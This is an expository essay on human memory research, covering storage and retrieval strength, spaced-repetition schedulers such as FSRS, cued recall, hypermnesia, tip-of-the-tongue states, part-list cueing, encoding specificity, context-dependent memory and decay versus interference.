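Flashcard programs need a model of memory to decide when to show each card again. In *Two components of long-term memory* (1995), Wozniak, Gorzelanczyk and Murakowski inferred from the best spacing of repetitions that long-term memory has two independent components. Right after a successful review, a person can almost certainly recall the answer, whether it was her first review of the card or her tenth. But she can wait much longer after the tenth before she needs to see the card again, so the two cases must differ in something besides the current chance of recall.

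Retrievability, R, is the probability that a person can recall the answer now. Stability, S, is how long the memory lasts without review. *Two-component model of memory*, one of Andy Matuschak's notes, gives the simplest relation between them:

R = exp(−t/S)

where t is the time since the last review. If S is 10 days, R falls to 0.37 after 10 days and 0.14 after 20. Each successful review returns R to about 1 and increases S, and the increase seems to be larger when R has fallen further. Unlike recall in Estes's model, which levels off at P, R goes all the way to zero.

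The Free Spaced Repetition Scheduler, or FSRS, which many people use with the flashcard program Anki, adds the difficulty of each card as a third variable. Its developer, Jarrett Ye, defines stability as the interval after which R is 90%. The exponential formula then becomes R = 0.9^(t/S), and a card with a stability of 10 days has a 50% chance of being recalled after 66 days. The project's introduction, *free spaced repetition scheduler*, equates stability with storage strength and retrievability with retrieval strength.

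Retrievability closely matches retrieval strength, but stability stops matching storage strength when someone forgets a card. FSRS then uses a separate formula to calculate a new stability, which is normally shorter than the old one. A learner who forgets a card with a stability of 100 days will therefore see it again much sooner than that. In the Bjorks' theory, the card's storage strength would not have fallen, and they would expect it to be higher after relearning than before.

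The drop in stability does not refute the Bjorks, because a program can only estimate how stable a memory is. Suppose a large set of cards have identical review histories, but half have a true stability of 30 days and half have one of 5 days. The program cannot distinguish them, so its best estimate for each card is the average, 17.5 days. After 30 days, a learner fails 10% of the stable cards and 47% of the unstable ones. About 82% of the failed cards are therefore unstable, and the failed cards' average stability is only about 9 days. The program should cut its estimate for those cards by almost half, even though no memory has become less stable.

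Averaging can also distort the shape of the forgetting curve. Suppose every memory follows R = exp(−t/S), but half have an S of 1 day and half an S of 10 days. Average recall drops by 36% on the first day but by only about 10% between days 10 and 11, because most of the fragile memories have already been forgotten. Forgetting seems to slow down even though each memory keeps fading at the same proportional rate. A power curve, which falls steeply at first and then flattens, might fit the average better than an exponential curve.

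The developers of FSRS have changed its forgetting curve more than once. *the history of fsrs for anki* records that version 4 introduced a power curve in July 2023. The newest version, FSRS-7, combines two power curves and gives each card two memory traces that fade at different speeds, according to Hackage's *haskell-fsrs*. A card's difficulty now affects how fast the memory fades, but no longer affects its stability after a lapse. These changes may well improve the timing of reviews, but they are weak evidence that a person has two traces for each card, since a mixture of two kinds of card could produce a similar curve.

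In these formulas, only time lowers R between reviews, whereas the Bjorks attribute the loss of access to learning and practising other things. These causes may be hard to separate in practice, because people learn other things all the time. SuperMemo Guru's *Memory stability*, from the makers of another flashcard program, uses the same two variables and names interference as the main cause of forgetting.

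### Crowding without damage

*The Geometry of Forgetting* represents memories as points in a space and measures how much forgetting comes from crowding. The researchers stored 1,000 facts from 30 simulated days and looked up each one on day 30, favouring newer memories. They fitted accuracy to a curve proportional to t^(−b), where t is the age of the memory. A larger b means steeper forgetting, and b is about 0.5 in human data.

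With no competing sentences, b was 0.009, so a memory ten times as old was still 98% as likely to be found. With 10,000 competing sentences, b was 0.460, and a memory ten times as old was only 35% as likely to be found. The paper concludes that competition, not time, causes the forgetting.

The size of this contrast depends heavily on the settings. A separate series of simulations started from the same 0.009 and added sentences from the same articles as the targets. In that series, 10,000 competitors raised b only to 0.105, and 40,000 raised it to 0.161. According to the paper, the figure of 0.460 comes from a tuned range of settings.

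Crowding also depended on the number of dimensions in the space. The 0.161 came from a space with 64 dimensions. With 128 dimensions, where neighbours are less likely to interfere, 40,000 competitors gave a b of only 0.020. One language model's space had 384 dimensions, but nearly all the variation lay in about 16 of them. In that space b was 0.678, and the program found only 27% of the targets before the researchers added any competitors from the same articles. The targets could still compete with one another, but the simulation also added noise that grew with age, so crowding may not explain all of the forgetting.

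Crowding makes intact points harder to find, but this does not demonstrate storage strength, because no point is better learned than any other. The simulation of spacing does not demonstrate it either. The program stored each fact three times and, after 30 days, found 99% of the facts whose repetitions were spread over two weeks but only 23% of those repeated within two minutes. The last copy of a spaced fact was about two weeks newer, so it had gathered less noise. This explains the benefit of spacing by memories getting worse with age, not by people learning more when access is low.

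### What a good fit can show

In the table, recall is perfect immediately after either one session or two spaced sessions, but three steps later it is 0.63 with one session and 0.73 with two. A model that gives each item a single strength, with a fixed rule for how it fades, has to predict the same later recall in both cases. If people's recall diverges like this under equal conditions, the model needs at least one more variable.

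A good fit does not show what that variable is. It might be the total share of learned elements, the stability of a card or the match between two contexts. A good fit also does not show that the variable is permanent, since Estes's learned share and the stability in FSRS can both fall, and models containing them still describe forgetting well.

Whether one memory fades more slowly than another can depend on the model. In some experiments, well-learned and poorly learned lists lose about the same number of percentage points over the same delay. Mensink and Raaijmakers call this equal forgetting, because context drifts at the same rate for both lists in their model. Geoffrey Loftus read the same results as slower forgetting of the well-learned list. Once recall of the well-learned list has fallen to the level where the other list began, the next few points take longer to lose than they did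 for the other list.

Response times can differ between conditions even when recall scores are equal. John Anderson gave people extra study to make up for interference, and found that they still answered more slowly than an equally accurate control group. In Mensink and Raaijmakers's explanation, the chance of finding a memory image depends on its strength relative to its competitors, while the chance of reconstructing the answer from it depends on its absolute strength. If speed depends only on finding the image, people can be slower but equally accurate. The result supports a second quantity in memory, though not necessarily storage strength.

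When Mensink and Raaijmakers fitted their model to Anderson's data, its misfit was 121.95, compared with 64.16 for Anderson's own model. But Anderson had also assumed that people get faster at reading the cue and deciding on a response. Without that assumption, his model's misfit rose to 110.86, so most of its advantage came from an assumption unrelated to how memories are stored. Anderson's later theory includes traces that decay. Mensink and Raaijmakers expected it to reproduce most of the same interference results as their model, in which the links between words do not decay.

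A better test would use a case where the models' predictions differ, such as the old and the recent address that are equally hard to recall before a brief restudy. In Estes's model, if the restudy teaches a fraction c of the active elements not yet learned, recall rises by c(1 − p), where p is present recall. Both addresses should therefore improve equally on an immediate test, whereas the Bjorks predict a larger improvement for the old one.

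## Words recalled only when a category is named

Estes's model and the Bjorks' theory both assume that people store more than they can recall at any one moment. Tulving and Pearlstone set out to show this for words people had heard only minutes earlier. They tested 948 high-school students in the Toronto area and analysed the results of 929, excluding 19 with incomplete recall sheets.

The students heard a list of words from a tape recorder. Each category name came just before its words, as in "weapons: bomb, cannon" or "crimes: treason, theft", and the students knew they had to remember only the words. Each of the nine lists had 12, 24 or 48 words, with one, two or four words per category. Everyone in a class heard the same list, and the experimenters did not tell them what the test would be like. Half the class then received a sheet of numbered blank lines, and the other half received a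 sheet of the category names, each followed by a blank line for each of its words.

Students given the category names recalled more words from every list than students without them, although the difference was not statistically significant for the list of 12 words in three categories. The gap was larger for longer lists and smaller when each category contained more words. It was widest for the list of 48 words from 48 categories, where students given the names recalled about 35 words and the others about 16. The students without the names must therefore have had many more words in storage than they wrote down.

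All the students then immediately took a second test, this time with the category names provided. Those who had been given the names on the first test recalled almost the same number of words as before (21.20 on average, compared with 21.17). Those who had been given only blank lines improved on every list except the one with 12 words in three categories, without hearing any of the words again. They still recalled slightly fewer words than the others, perhaps because writing down some words on the first test had made the rest harder to recall.

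Students who see "weapons" might write "bomb" without remembering it from the tape. Tulving and Pearlstone estimated the effect of such guessing for 24 words in six categories, the list with the smallest significant gap in recall between students given the category names and those who weren't. Students given the names wrote 17.7 words on average and got 15.1 right, while the others wrote 14.6 and got 13.4 right. The names produced 3.1 extra answers, of which 1.7 were correct. In published norms of the words people give for each category, the average word on this list had a probability of 0.052. At that rate, 3.1 guesses should have produced only 0.16 correct answers.

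Guessing cannot explain the widest gap either. Suppose a student guessed one word for each of the 32 categories that students given blank lines typically missed, and her chance of being right each time was 0.078, the highest average for any of the lists. She would gain only 2.5 words.

A cleverer strategy would be to think of one weapon after another until one sounded familiar. This might work quite well, because most of the words were common members of their categories. Tulving and Pearlstone concluded that the students had stored enough to produce the word directly. This strategy would also require some trace of the word in storage, but perhaps a weaker one.

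### Reaching a category and recalling its words

Tulving and Pearlstone split each student's score into the number of categories from which the student recalled at least one word and the average number of words recalled from each of those categories. Giving students the category names raised only the first number. Across the six lists with more than one word per category, students recalled an average of 2.32 words from each category in which they recalled any, with or without the names. The average also varied little with list length, from 2.21 for 24 words to 2.18 for 48.

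Students with blank lines also recalled the words in clusters. After writing a word from a category that had more than one word, they wrote another from the same category about nine times out of ten.

Tulving and Pearlstone concluded that remembering a category and recalling the words in it are separate processes. A student given only blank lines might forget that the list had included weapons, but once she remembered, she could recall "bomb" and "cannon" as well as anyone else. This also explains why category names helped so little when the list had 12 words in three categories, since students could easily remember three categories on their own.

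Comparisons between lists are harder to interpret than comparisons within a list, because lists with more categories took longer to play. The tape allowed three seconds for each category name and one for each word, so 48 words took 192 seconds in 48 categories but only 84 seconds in 12. This does not affect the main result, because students who were given the category names at recall heard each list at the same speed as those who were not.

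### Recovery over repeated tests

Missed words can also come back without a cue from the experimenter, as some did when Tulving had people recall the same list three times. *Spontaneous remembering after recall failure* (1974) describes a stricter version, in which people learned lists of 20 words and the experimenter never presented a word again once they had recalled it. They sometimes missed such a word on a later attempt, but most of the missed words came back on their own. In the end, people recalled almost all 20.

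On repeated tests, people recover some items and lose others. If they recover more than they lose, their total recall rises, which psychologists call hypermnesia. In 1974 Erdelyi and Becker found such a rise for pictures but not for words, according to *Effects of Visual Imagery Ability on Hypermnesia for Pictures and Words*. Later experiments found it for both. Hirsch, Kliegl and Bäuml (2026) point out in *Boosting hypermnesia with a cued-recall test format* that the rise is often only two to five percentage points. Even a rise this small is a problem for the simplest version of Estes's model, which predicts that losses will always outnumber gains.

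Part of the rise may come from having more time to search. Roediger and Thorpe, in *The role of recall time in producing hypermnesia*, gave some people three short tests and others a single test of the same total length. Both groups recalled the same number of different items, though later experiments have challenged this result. Waiting alone does not seem to help. In *Hypermnesia* (1982), 120 students studied 60 pictures, and the delay before a first test did not change their scores. When the time since study was the same, those who had already taken more tests recalled more pictures.

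People may also miss a word because it comes to mind a few seconds too late. Hirsch and colleagues showed people the first letters of 15 studied words, one at a time, for six seconds each. After a half-hour delay, recall rose by about 15 percentage points over three tests. Between the first two tests, people gained an average of 2.11 words and lost 0.57. This unusually large rise did not occur when the test showed all the letters at once and let people answer in any order. Some of the gains therefore probably came from people who thought of a word just after its letter disappeared and saved it for the next test.

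People might also become more willing to guess or to write down a word they are unsure of. If someone held a word back on the first test and reported it on the second, the word was stored and accessible both times, so its late appearance does not show that access changed.

Erdelyi and Becker introduced forced recall, in which people must fill every line on the sheet, guessing if necessary, to keep their standards for reporting an item the same from test to test. Wallner and Bäuml (2018), in *Hypermnesia and the Role of Delay between Study and Test*, compared this method with free recall. In free recall, recall rose more across tests after a long delay than after a short one, mainly because people lost fewer items between tests. In forced recall, it rose when testing began 11.5 minutes after study but not when it began a week after. Looser standards may therefore contribute to the rise in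 free recall after a long delay, although having to guess could itself affect later tests.

Roediger, Srinivas and Waddill (1989), in *How Much Does Guessing Influence Recall?*, note that even large changes in people's standards for reporting a word had only small effects on how much they recalled, though the effects were larger after a week than on an immediate test. When people recall a list of unrelated words without cues, a pure guess is very unlikely to be right.

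Payne and Roediger, in *Hypermnesia occurs in recall but not in recognition*, found no reliable improvement when people took repeated recognition tests. Recognition takes much less searching than recall, so this result would make sense if repeated attempts help people search for words without changing the stored information.

### Feeling that one knows

People often feel sure they know a word they cannot produce. Brown and McNeill (1966), in *The "tip of the tongue" phenomenon*, brought on several hundred such states by reading out definitions of uncommon English words and asking people for the words. Before people recalled a word, they knew some of its letters, how many syllables it had and which one carried the main stress. The closer they were to recalling it, the more accurate this information was.

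Cleary and Schwartz (2025), in *Introduction and History of Research on Tip-of-the-Tongue States*, describe this state as a feeling that we can or will remember something. Correct details about the word are better evidence that it is stored than the feeling is, because the person has already retrieved those parts of it.

In *What does a person in a "TOT" state know*, Koriat and Lieblich (1974) repeated the experiment with 56 people and broadly confirmed the result. They also found that people could give correct details of a word even after saying they did not know it. But some of these details may have been good guesses, since the definition of a technical term, for example, suggests a long word.

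In 1965 J. T. Hart introduced a way to test people's feeling that they know an answer they can't recall. People try to answer a question, and if they fail, they judge whether they would recognise the answer. They then try to pick it from several options. Their judgments predict correct choices better than chance, though far from perfectly.

Hart proposed that people have an internal monitor that detects whether an item is stored in memory, even when they cannot retrieve it. Koriat (1993), in *How Do We Know That We Know?*, compares this monitor to a computer's directory, which lists a file without opening it. If people had such a monitor, a feeling of knowing would be almost direct evidence that the memory is still stored.

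Koriat thinks people can judge whether they know an answer without a monitor that inspects what is in storage. In his account, they search for the answer and judge by how much comes to mind and how easily, whether or not it is correct. These judgments are accurate, he argues, mainly because what people remember is usually correct. Suppose that some part of an answer comes to mind for 60 out of 100 questions, and that it is correct for 50 of those 60. Someone who claims to know the answer whenever anything comes to mind will be right five times out of six.

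The two accounts make different predictions when most of what comes to mind is wrong. In one of Koriat's earlier studies, people matched pairs of opposites in English with pairs in unrelated languages. Higher ratings went with better accuracy on items that most people got right, but with worse accuracy on those that most people got wrong. A monitor that detected the right answer should have given higher ratings to correct answers on both kinds of item. However, the task required people to work out the meaning of foreign words rather than recall something from memory.

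Experiments on memory had often counted only the correct parts of an answer. In one by Blake, people memorised three-letter strings and, when they failed to recall a string, judged whether they would recognise it. They said they would in 32% of cases when they had recalled none of its letters, and in 73% when they had recalled two. But if people cannot tell which of their letters are correct, wrong letters should increase the feeling of knowing too. Koriat tested this with four-letter strings. He let people report only the letters they wanted to and asked for a judgment every time, even after perfect recall. He concluded that the results count against the idea that people have direct access to a memory monitor.

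If Koriat is right, a person who strongly feels that they know an answer is more likely to have it stored, but only later recall can confirm that they do.

### Cues that make recall worse

Category names help people recall a list, but giving them some of the listed words can make the others harder to recall. In the late 1960s, Norman Slamecka gave people part of a list as a reminder, and they recalled slightly fewer of the remaining words than people who got no reminder. He had expected the reminder to help because he thought people store a list as a set of linked words. *Retrieval as a Self-limiting Process* (Bjork, Bjork and Caughey, 2007) quotes his later account, in which he calls himself "annoyingly disappointed". After six more experiments, he gave up the idea of direct links between the words. Researchers at first dismissed this part-list cueing effect as an artifact of the procedure,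 according to *Self-paced part-list cuing*, but it has held up for five decades.

In *Inhibition in recall from cueing with recall targets*, Roediger showed everyone the category names and showed some people words from the categories as well. Those people recalled fewer of the remaining words, and the more words he showed them, the fewer they recalled. Showing more words usually leaves fewer to recall, so he also compared conditions with the same number of words left, and the effect remained.

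In Roediger's explanation, a cue helps if it leads to a category that the person would otherwise have missed. If she can already reach the category, extra words from it only hinder her recall. He relied on a model by Dewey Rundus, in which a person searches a category and finds each word with a probability equal to its share of the total strength, much as in Mensink and Raaijmakers's later model. Recalling a word strengthens it, so she may keep finding it. She gives up on the category after a certain number of searches in a row without a new word. Roediger assumed that seeing a word on the test sheet has the same effect as recalling it.

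For example, suppose a category contains four words, each with a strength of 1, and the experimenter shows the person two of them, which raises their strength to 3. Each search then has a 6 in 8 chance of finding a word she has just seen. If she gives up after three searches without a new word, she has a 42% chance of recalling neither of the other two. If the words she saw had stayed at a strength of 1, the chance would have been 12.5%.

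In *Recall as a self-limiting process*, Roediger gave people the names of only some of the categories on a list. They recalled more words from the named categories but fewer from the others, and the loss grew as he named more categories. People missed more of the unnamed categories entirely, but when they remembered one, they recalled about as many of its words as usual. In another of his experiments, extra time did not make up for the harm done by part-list cues.

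Recalling some words may also make it harder to recall the others. In *Inhibiting effects of recall*, Roediger argues that this partly explains why people recall less than they have stored.

Rundus's model does not explain all the findings on part-list cueing. Lehmer and Bäuml (2018), in *The Many Faces of Part-List Cuing*, review experiments in which people took a second test without the cues. When people had studied the list in a way that built strong links between the words, the harm disappeared on the second test. This fits better with the idea that the cues disrupted the order in which people planned to recall the words, since under Rundus's model the strengthened competitors should have stayed strong. When people had studied the list only once, without special instructions, the harm persisted. Lehmer and Bäuml attribute this mainly to inhibition, which makes the remaining words less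 active and therefore harder to recall.

In one experiment, part-list cues reduced recall after a few minutes but improved it after 48 hours, possibly because the cues reminded people of the situation in which they had studied the list.

### How many of the missed words were still in storage

Without category names, Tulving and Pearlstone's students missed about 32 of 48 words, each from a different category. The names brought back about 20 of these, or about 17 after subtracting a generous estimate of 2.5 lucky guesses. At least half of the missed words must therefore have been in storage. The true share could be much higher, since Tulving and Pearlstone thought stronger cues might bring back more words, but the experiment cannot show what happened to the rest.

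For 12 words in three categories, the same calculation identifies few, if any, of the missed words as still in storage. The others were not necessarily lost, because students could remember the three categories without help, so the names added little to what they knew. For a similar reason, when 48 words came from 12 categories, students missed about a third of the words in the categories they reached, even with the names in front of them. If a student already remembers that the list included weapons, seeing the word "weapons" does not help them recall the fourth one.

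The students also took the test within minutes of hearing the list, so the result does not show how much forgetting over days or years is a failure of access. Tulving and Psotka later used category names to study forgetting caused by learning further lists. The tape gave each category name just before its words, so students could have stored them together. According to the principle of encoding specificity, a cue should work best in that case, and a category name they had not heard with the words might have helped them less.

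## Encoding specificity and context

The category names in Tulving and Pearlstone's experiment could have helped recall for two reasons. English speakers already link "weapon" with "bomb", and the students had just heard the two together. Later experiments separated these reasons by using cues that had only one of these links to a word.

### Weak cues that help and strong cues that fail

In 1968 Tulving and Osler had people study words either alone or beside a weakly related word. The related word helped on the test only if people had seen it at study. Tulving and Osler concluded that a cue works only if people store its relation to an item when they store the item. This principle is called encoding specificity.

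Thomson and Tulving (1970), in *Associative Encoding and Retrieval*, reported three experiments in response to an anonymous reviewer. The reviewer had "vehement objections" and asked whether they really meant that an experimenter cannot use what people already know to help them recall. According to the rival view, associative continuity, a strong existing link between two words lets either one bring back the other, however the person studied them.

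They chose 48 words from published norms of word association, each with a strong and a weak cue. On average, 42% of people give the chosen word in response to its strong cue, and 1% give it in response to its weak cue. The strong cue for BLACK was "white" and the weak cue was "train". For STEAK, they were "meat" and "knife". In the first experiment, separate groups of 15 students studied 24 of the words for three seconds each. The table gives the average number of words they recalled.

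| Shown beside each word at study | No cue at test | Weak cue at test | Strong cue at test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 14.1 | 11.1 | 19.0 |
| Weak cue | 10.7 | 15.7 | 13.9 |
| Strong cue | 12.2 | 9.2 | 20.2 |

As in the 1968 experiment, weak cues helped only students who had studied them. The critical result is that students who studied weak cues and then saw strong ones recalled an average of 13.9 words. Encoding specificity predicts no more than the 10.7 words that students recalled without cues, and associative continuity predicts about 19. Thomson and Tulving suspected that some students had ignored the weak cues and stored the words as if they had been shown alone.

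In the second experiment, students had a reason to pay attention to the weak cues they studied, because on two lists those cues came back at the test. They recalled an average of 18.3 words out of 24 on these lists. Then the test changed without warning. Students who now got no cues recalled 7.1 words, and two groups who got strong cues recalled 5.4 and 5.5, which was not significantly different from having no cues. The strong cues did help students who had studied the words alone. These students had averaged 11.0 words without cues, and they recalled more than 16 when the strong cues unexpectedly appeared.

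The sudden change might have confused people, so in the third experiment the test sheet listed old and new cues in separate columns. After studying weak cues, people recalled 73% of the words with the same cues and 33% with strong new ones. The experiment had no condition without cues, but 33% is close to what people had recalled without them in the earlier experiments. When people studied strong cues and were tested with weak new ones, recall fell to 3%. Thomson and Tulving could not explain why it was so low, and they admitted that the gap between 33% and 3% fits associative continuity better. If people had stored neither kind of new cue, both should have been equally useless.

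Guessing may account for part of that gap, since "white" suggests "black" even to someone who remembers nothing of the list. But it makes the second experiment more puzzling. According to the norms, students would have got about 10 of the 24 right by writing down the first word that each strong cue brought to mind, but they got fewer than 6. Either they did not try this, or they thought of the right words and rejected them. Bahrick, who had told people to guess if necessary, had found that strong cues helped considerably even when people had not studied them.

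### Recalling a word without recognising it

In 1973, Tulving and Thomson devised a procedure in which people often fail to recognize a word that they later recall. People first study a list of pairs such as "train" and BLACK. They then see "white", write down the words it brings to mind, and mark any they recognize from the list. Many write "black" but do not mark it. When they later see "train" again, they recall BLACK.

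Recalling a word after failing to recognise it is a problem for any theory in which each memory has a single strength and recognition requires less of it than recall does. Suppose a person needs a strength of 0.3 to recognise a word and 0.6 to recall it. If she does not recognise BLACK, its strength must be below 0.3, but if she recalls it a few minutes later, its strength must then be at least 0.6. A defender of the theory could reply that writing "black" in between strengthened the memory.

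An earlier experiment avoids this difficulty because recall came first. Tulving (1968), in *When is recall higher than recognition?*, had 16 psychology students learn 48 pairs such as TOOTH–ACHE and AIR–PORT until they could recall the second word of every pair on two trials in a row. They then received a sheet with those 48 second words and 48 others, and checked off the ones they had learned, with no time limit. On average, they missed 4.6 of the words they had just recalled twice.

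They also checked fewer than one of the new words on average, so they may have been too cautious. A person who demands more certainty to check a word than to say it aloud could produce this result even if each memory had only one strength. But caution is an odd explanation for people who had just got the whole list right, and Tulving offered a simpler one, that the two tests supply different cues. In the recall test students saw TOOTH. In the recognition test they saw ACHE alone, though they had studied it only as the end of "toothache". He expected that if the recognition sheet had shown TOOTH beside ACHE, they would have recognised at least as many words as they recalled.

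The word shown in a recognition test is itself a cue, and it can fail like any other. The test therefore does not directly measure what is in storage, and someone who sincerely denies having studied a word may still have it in memory.

### Places and states

The philosopher John Locke described a young man who learned to dance in a room with an old trunk in it. Afterwards he could dance well only when that trunk, or one like it, was in the room. Psychologists call memory context-dependent when recall depends on being in the same surroundings, and state-dependent when it depends on being in the same mood or equally drunk.

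The best-known experiment on how place affects recall is in Godden and Baddeley's *Context-Dependent Memory in Two Natural Environments* (1975). Near Oban in Scotland, 16 divers heard lists of 36 unrelated words, either at the water's edge or sitting on the bottom about 6 metres down. They heard each list twice and then copied some digits. After four minutes they wrote down the words they remembered, either in the same place or in the other one. Each diver did all four combinations of learning and recall place, on different days.

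The divers recalled an average of 13.5 of the words they had learned on land when tested on land, and 8.6 when tested underwater. They recalled 11.4 of the words they had learned underwater when tested underwater, and 8.4 when tested on land. Neither place was better overall, so the difference came from whether the divers were tested where they had learned the words.

Getting into or out of the water might have disturbed the divers or stopped them from rehearsing. In a second experiment, another group learned and recalled words on land, and on one of two days they had to swim and dive during the four-minute wait. They recalled 8.7 words with the dive and 8.4 without it, so the disturbance did not lower recall. However, their score without the dive was about five words lower than divers had scored under the same conditions in the first experiment. Godden and Baddeley attributed this to noise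 from other diving groups and to the volunteers' inexperience with being tested.

Nobody published a replication of the 1975 experiment for more than 40 years. Then Murre (2021), in *The Godden and Baddeley (1975) experiment on context-dependent memory on land and underwater*, tested 16 Dutch divers and found no benefit from learning and recalling words in the same place. When the divers had learned words underwater, they recalled more of them on land than underwater. The underwater loudspeakers may have made learning harder, but that would not explain why the divers recalled those words better on land.

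The conditions were quite different from those at Oban. Murre used a heated indoor pool 1.8 metres deep, which may have felt much more like dry land than the sea bed did. A television crew filmed the experiment. Each diver completed all four conditions in about an hour and a half, so earlier lists had more chance to interfere with later ones. Divers in the matching conditions also left the place where they had learned the words and came back before the test.

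Murre thought 16 divers would be enough because he estimated the original effect at no less than 2.7 standard deviations. That estimate leaves out most of the variation between divers. In the original experiment, divers recalled about 4 more words when the place matched, and the scores within each condition had a standard deviation of about 4.4, so the effect is about 0.9 by the more usual measure. That is still large. When Smith and Vela combined the research on surroundings and memory in 2001, they found a reliable effect averaging only 0.28. A study of 16 people would usually miss an effect that small.

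Murre's result therefore gives good reason to doubt that the effect is as large as the original experiment suggests, but little reason to doubt that it exists. Murre's *Addendum* (2022) corrected the statistical analysis and still concluded that the replication had failed. *The Use of Virtual Reality In a Replication of Godden and Baddeley* (Bibik, Arnett and colleagues, 2026) also found no effect, although virtual water lacks the cold and weightlessness of real water.

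Smith and Vela also found that surroundings matter less when people concentrate on other things while learning, such as the meanings of the words and the links between them. Surroundings also matter less when the test provides better cues. They call this outshining. The effect of surroundings also shrinks when people imagine the original place during the test, presumably because this supplies the missing cues.

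These conditions help explain why the effect does not always appear. Simply Psychology's *Context Dependent Memory* describes a later experiment in which Godden and Baddeley tested recognition instead of recall and found no effect of being on land or underwater. In a recognition test, the word itself serves as a cue. However, Murre notes that more recent studies have found some effects of surroundings on recognition. Rutherford confirmed that returning to the original surroundings can help free recall. In a second experiment, doing so helped people who had processed the words superficially but not those who had processed them more deeply.

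Outshining may also explain why Thomson and Tulving's weak cues had a much larger effect than rooms. Their students saw each cue beside its word and were told to use it, whereas people in a room have little reason to connect it with a list of words. A change of surroundings probably accounts for only a small part of ordinary forgetting.

### The risk of circularity

Encoding specificity is hard to refute if people judge whether a cue matched what was stored only by whether it worked. They can then explain any success as a match and any failure as a mismatch.

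Thomson and Tulving attributed the recall score of 13.9 in their first experiment to students ignoring the weak cues, an explanation that was nearly circular. They then tested it by changing the procedure so that students would rely on the weak cues, and the strong cues stopped helping. An experimenter who controls what people study can predict which cues will work before seeing any recall scores, and the prediction can turn out to be wrong.

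Tulving's later wording is harder to test. *Aging and Memory as Discrimination* (Badham, Poirier and colleagues, 2016) quotes him as writing that the trace and the cue "must be compatible for remembering to occur", and that there are many ways to think about compatibility. Without a separate measure of compatibility, no experiment could contradict this claim, so it works better as advice to study encoding and retrieval together than as a hypothesis about either.

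### Cues that single out one item

Nairne (2002), in *The myth of the encoding-retrieval match*, argues that a closer match between cue and item usually goes with better recall but does not cause it. Recall depends on how well the cue distinguishes the item from everything else the person might retrieve, so a cue can match an item and still fail to retrieve it. He compares this to brightness, which depends on how much light an object gives off relative to its surroundings.

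Suppose someone has to recall one of several events and gets two of its features as cues. The second feature should help if only that event has it. If all the events have it, the cues match the event just as closely, but the second feature does not narrow down the search.

Lu and Goh (2009), in *Testing the Myth of the Encoding-Retrieval Match*, carried out this thought experiment with 40 students. On each trial, the students studied ten pairs of unrelated words, such as ABORT and DONKEY. They then tried to recall one of the second words, either from "abort" alone or from "abort" together with "a four-footed animal". When DONKEY was the only animal, the extra cue raised recall from 24% to 37%. When all ten second words were animals, recall was 28% with or without the extra cue.

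The category name did not help students who saw ten animals in a row, although they were, if anything, more likely to think of a donkey as an animal. This counts against the objection that students might not have stored the name with DONKEY because it was never on the list. In 2012 Goh and Lu published a journal article with the same title, and Badham and colleagues summarise its result in the same way.

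The ratio rule in Mensink and Raaijmakers's model gives the same pattern. Suppose "abort" has a link of 1 to the donkey pair and 0.1 to each of the other nine pairs. With no other competitors, a search finds the donkey pair with probability 1/1.9, or 0.53. Adding a second cue with a link of 1 to all ten pairs leaves this unchanged, because it multiplies every term by the same number. A second cue with a link of 1 to the donkey pair and 0.1 to each of the others raises the probability to 1/1.09, or 0.92.

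Lu and Goh's second experiment shows that match still matters when competition is held constant. People studied pairs such as TEA and POT, and later saw the cue they had studied, a strongly related new cue, or a weakly related new one.

| Other words on the list | Studied cue | Strong new cue | Weak new cue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unrelated to the cue | 41% | 35% | 17% |
| Strongly related to the cue | 24% | 16% | 1% |

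Studied cues produced the best recall in both rows, and competition lowered recall with every kind of cue. But strong new cues worked much better than weak new ones, as in Thomson and Tulving's third experiment, so the links people already had between words do seem to help recall. Each kind of cue had its own set of words to recall, and some sets may have been easier, so the cues can't be compared cleanly.

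A cue shared by several items can impair retrieval. In *Memory as Discrimination*, Poirier, Nairne and colleagues (2012) taught people which pictures went together, so that one or two could later serve as cues for another. Some cues belonged to a single target and others to two. In one experiment, adding a shared cue to a distinctive one made retrieval less efficient, even though it showed people more of what they had studied. Badham and colleagues repeated the experiment with 36 younger and 36 older adults. In both groups, an additional cue was useful only if it helped distinguish the target from its competitors.

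### Retrieval strength for a particular cue

The Bjorks say that retrieval strength depends heavily on the cues at hand. Thomson and Tulving's experiments support a stronger conclusion, that an item has a retrieval strength only relative to a particular cue. In their first experiment, students who had studied the words alone recalled 79% of them with strong cues and 46% with weak ones. In the third, people who had studied the same words beside weak cues recalled 33% with strong cues and 73% with weak ones. We couldn't use a single retrieval strength for BLACK to predict whether "white" or "train" would be the better cue, because that depends on how the person studied the word.

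Retrieval strength should therefore be written R(i, q), a function of both the item *i* and the cue *q*. Wixted's condition for forgetting is already consistent with this notation, since it keeps the cue the same. Storage strength does not depend on the test, so it needs no *q*.

Comparing two items is difficult because how easily each is recalled depends on the cue. An old address and a recent one may be equally hard to recall when someone asks for them, but a photograph of the old street may bring back the old address at once. To test whether the old address gains more from a reminder, an experimenter would have to make sure the two were equally hard to recall with the cue used on the test.

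Encoding specificity also complicates comparisons over time. An experimenter can give a person the same printed cue in two tests a month apart, but the person's surroundings and mood, which are also cues, will have changed.

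## Decay or interference: experiments on the time between study and test

Over a month between two tests, a person's surroundings and mood change, and she also forms new memories. According to decay theories, people forget because memory traces weaken with time, whatever else they learn. According to interference theories, they forget because of other learning. Psychologists call the interference *retroactive* if that learning came after the forgotten material, and *proactive* if it came before.

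Decay would be a loss of storage, but interference could affect either storage or access, depending on how it works.

| Account | What goes wrong | What is lost |
|---|---|---|
| Decay | The trace weakens with time | Storage |
| Unlearning | Learning a new answer to a cue weakens the old answer | Storage |
| Disrupted consolidation | New learning disturbs a trace that has not yet stabilised | Storage |
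| Competition, or blocking | Other memories come to mind instead | Access |
| Inhibition | Retrieving one memory suppresses its competitors | Access |
| Changed cues | Nothing at the test leads to the item | Access |

Time and activity are hard to separate because a person who waits longer also does more. Wixted (2004), in *The Psychology and Neuroscience of Forgetting*, describes an ideal experiment in which people learn something and then spend the delay with their brains working normally but their minds at rest. Decay could then proceed without any new learning. Nobody can arrange this with people who are awake. If they have nothing to do, they may rehearse the material, and if the experimenter gives them a task to prevent that, the task may interfere.

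### Sleep, waking and the passage of time

In 1924, John Jenkins and Karl Dallenbach came close to the ideal experiment by having people sleep between study and test. Their only subjects were two students, who lived in the laboratory during the experiment. The students learned lists of ten nonsense syllables, then either slept or went about their day, and tried to recall the list one, two, four or eight hours later. They recalled about 9% of the syllables after eight hours awake and about 56% after eight hours of sleep. Almost all the forgetting during sleep happened in the first two hours.

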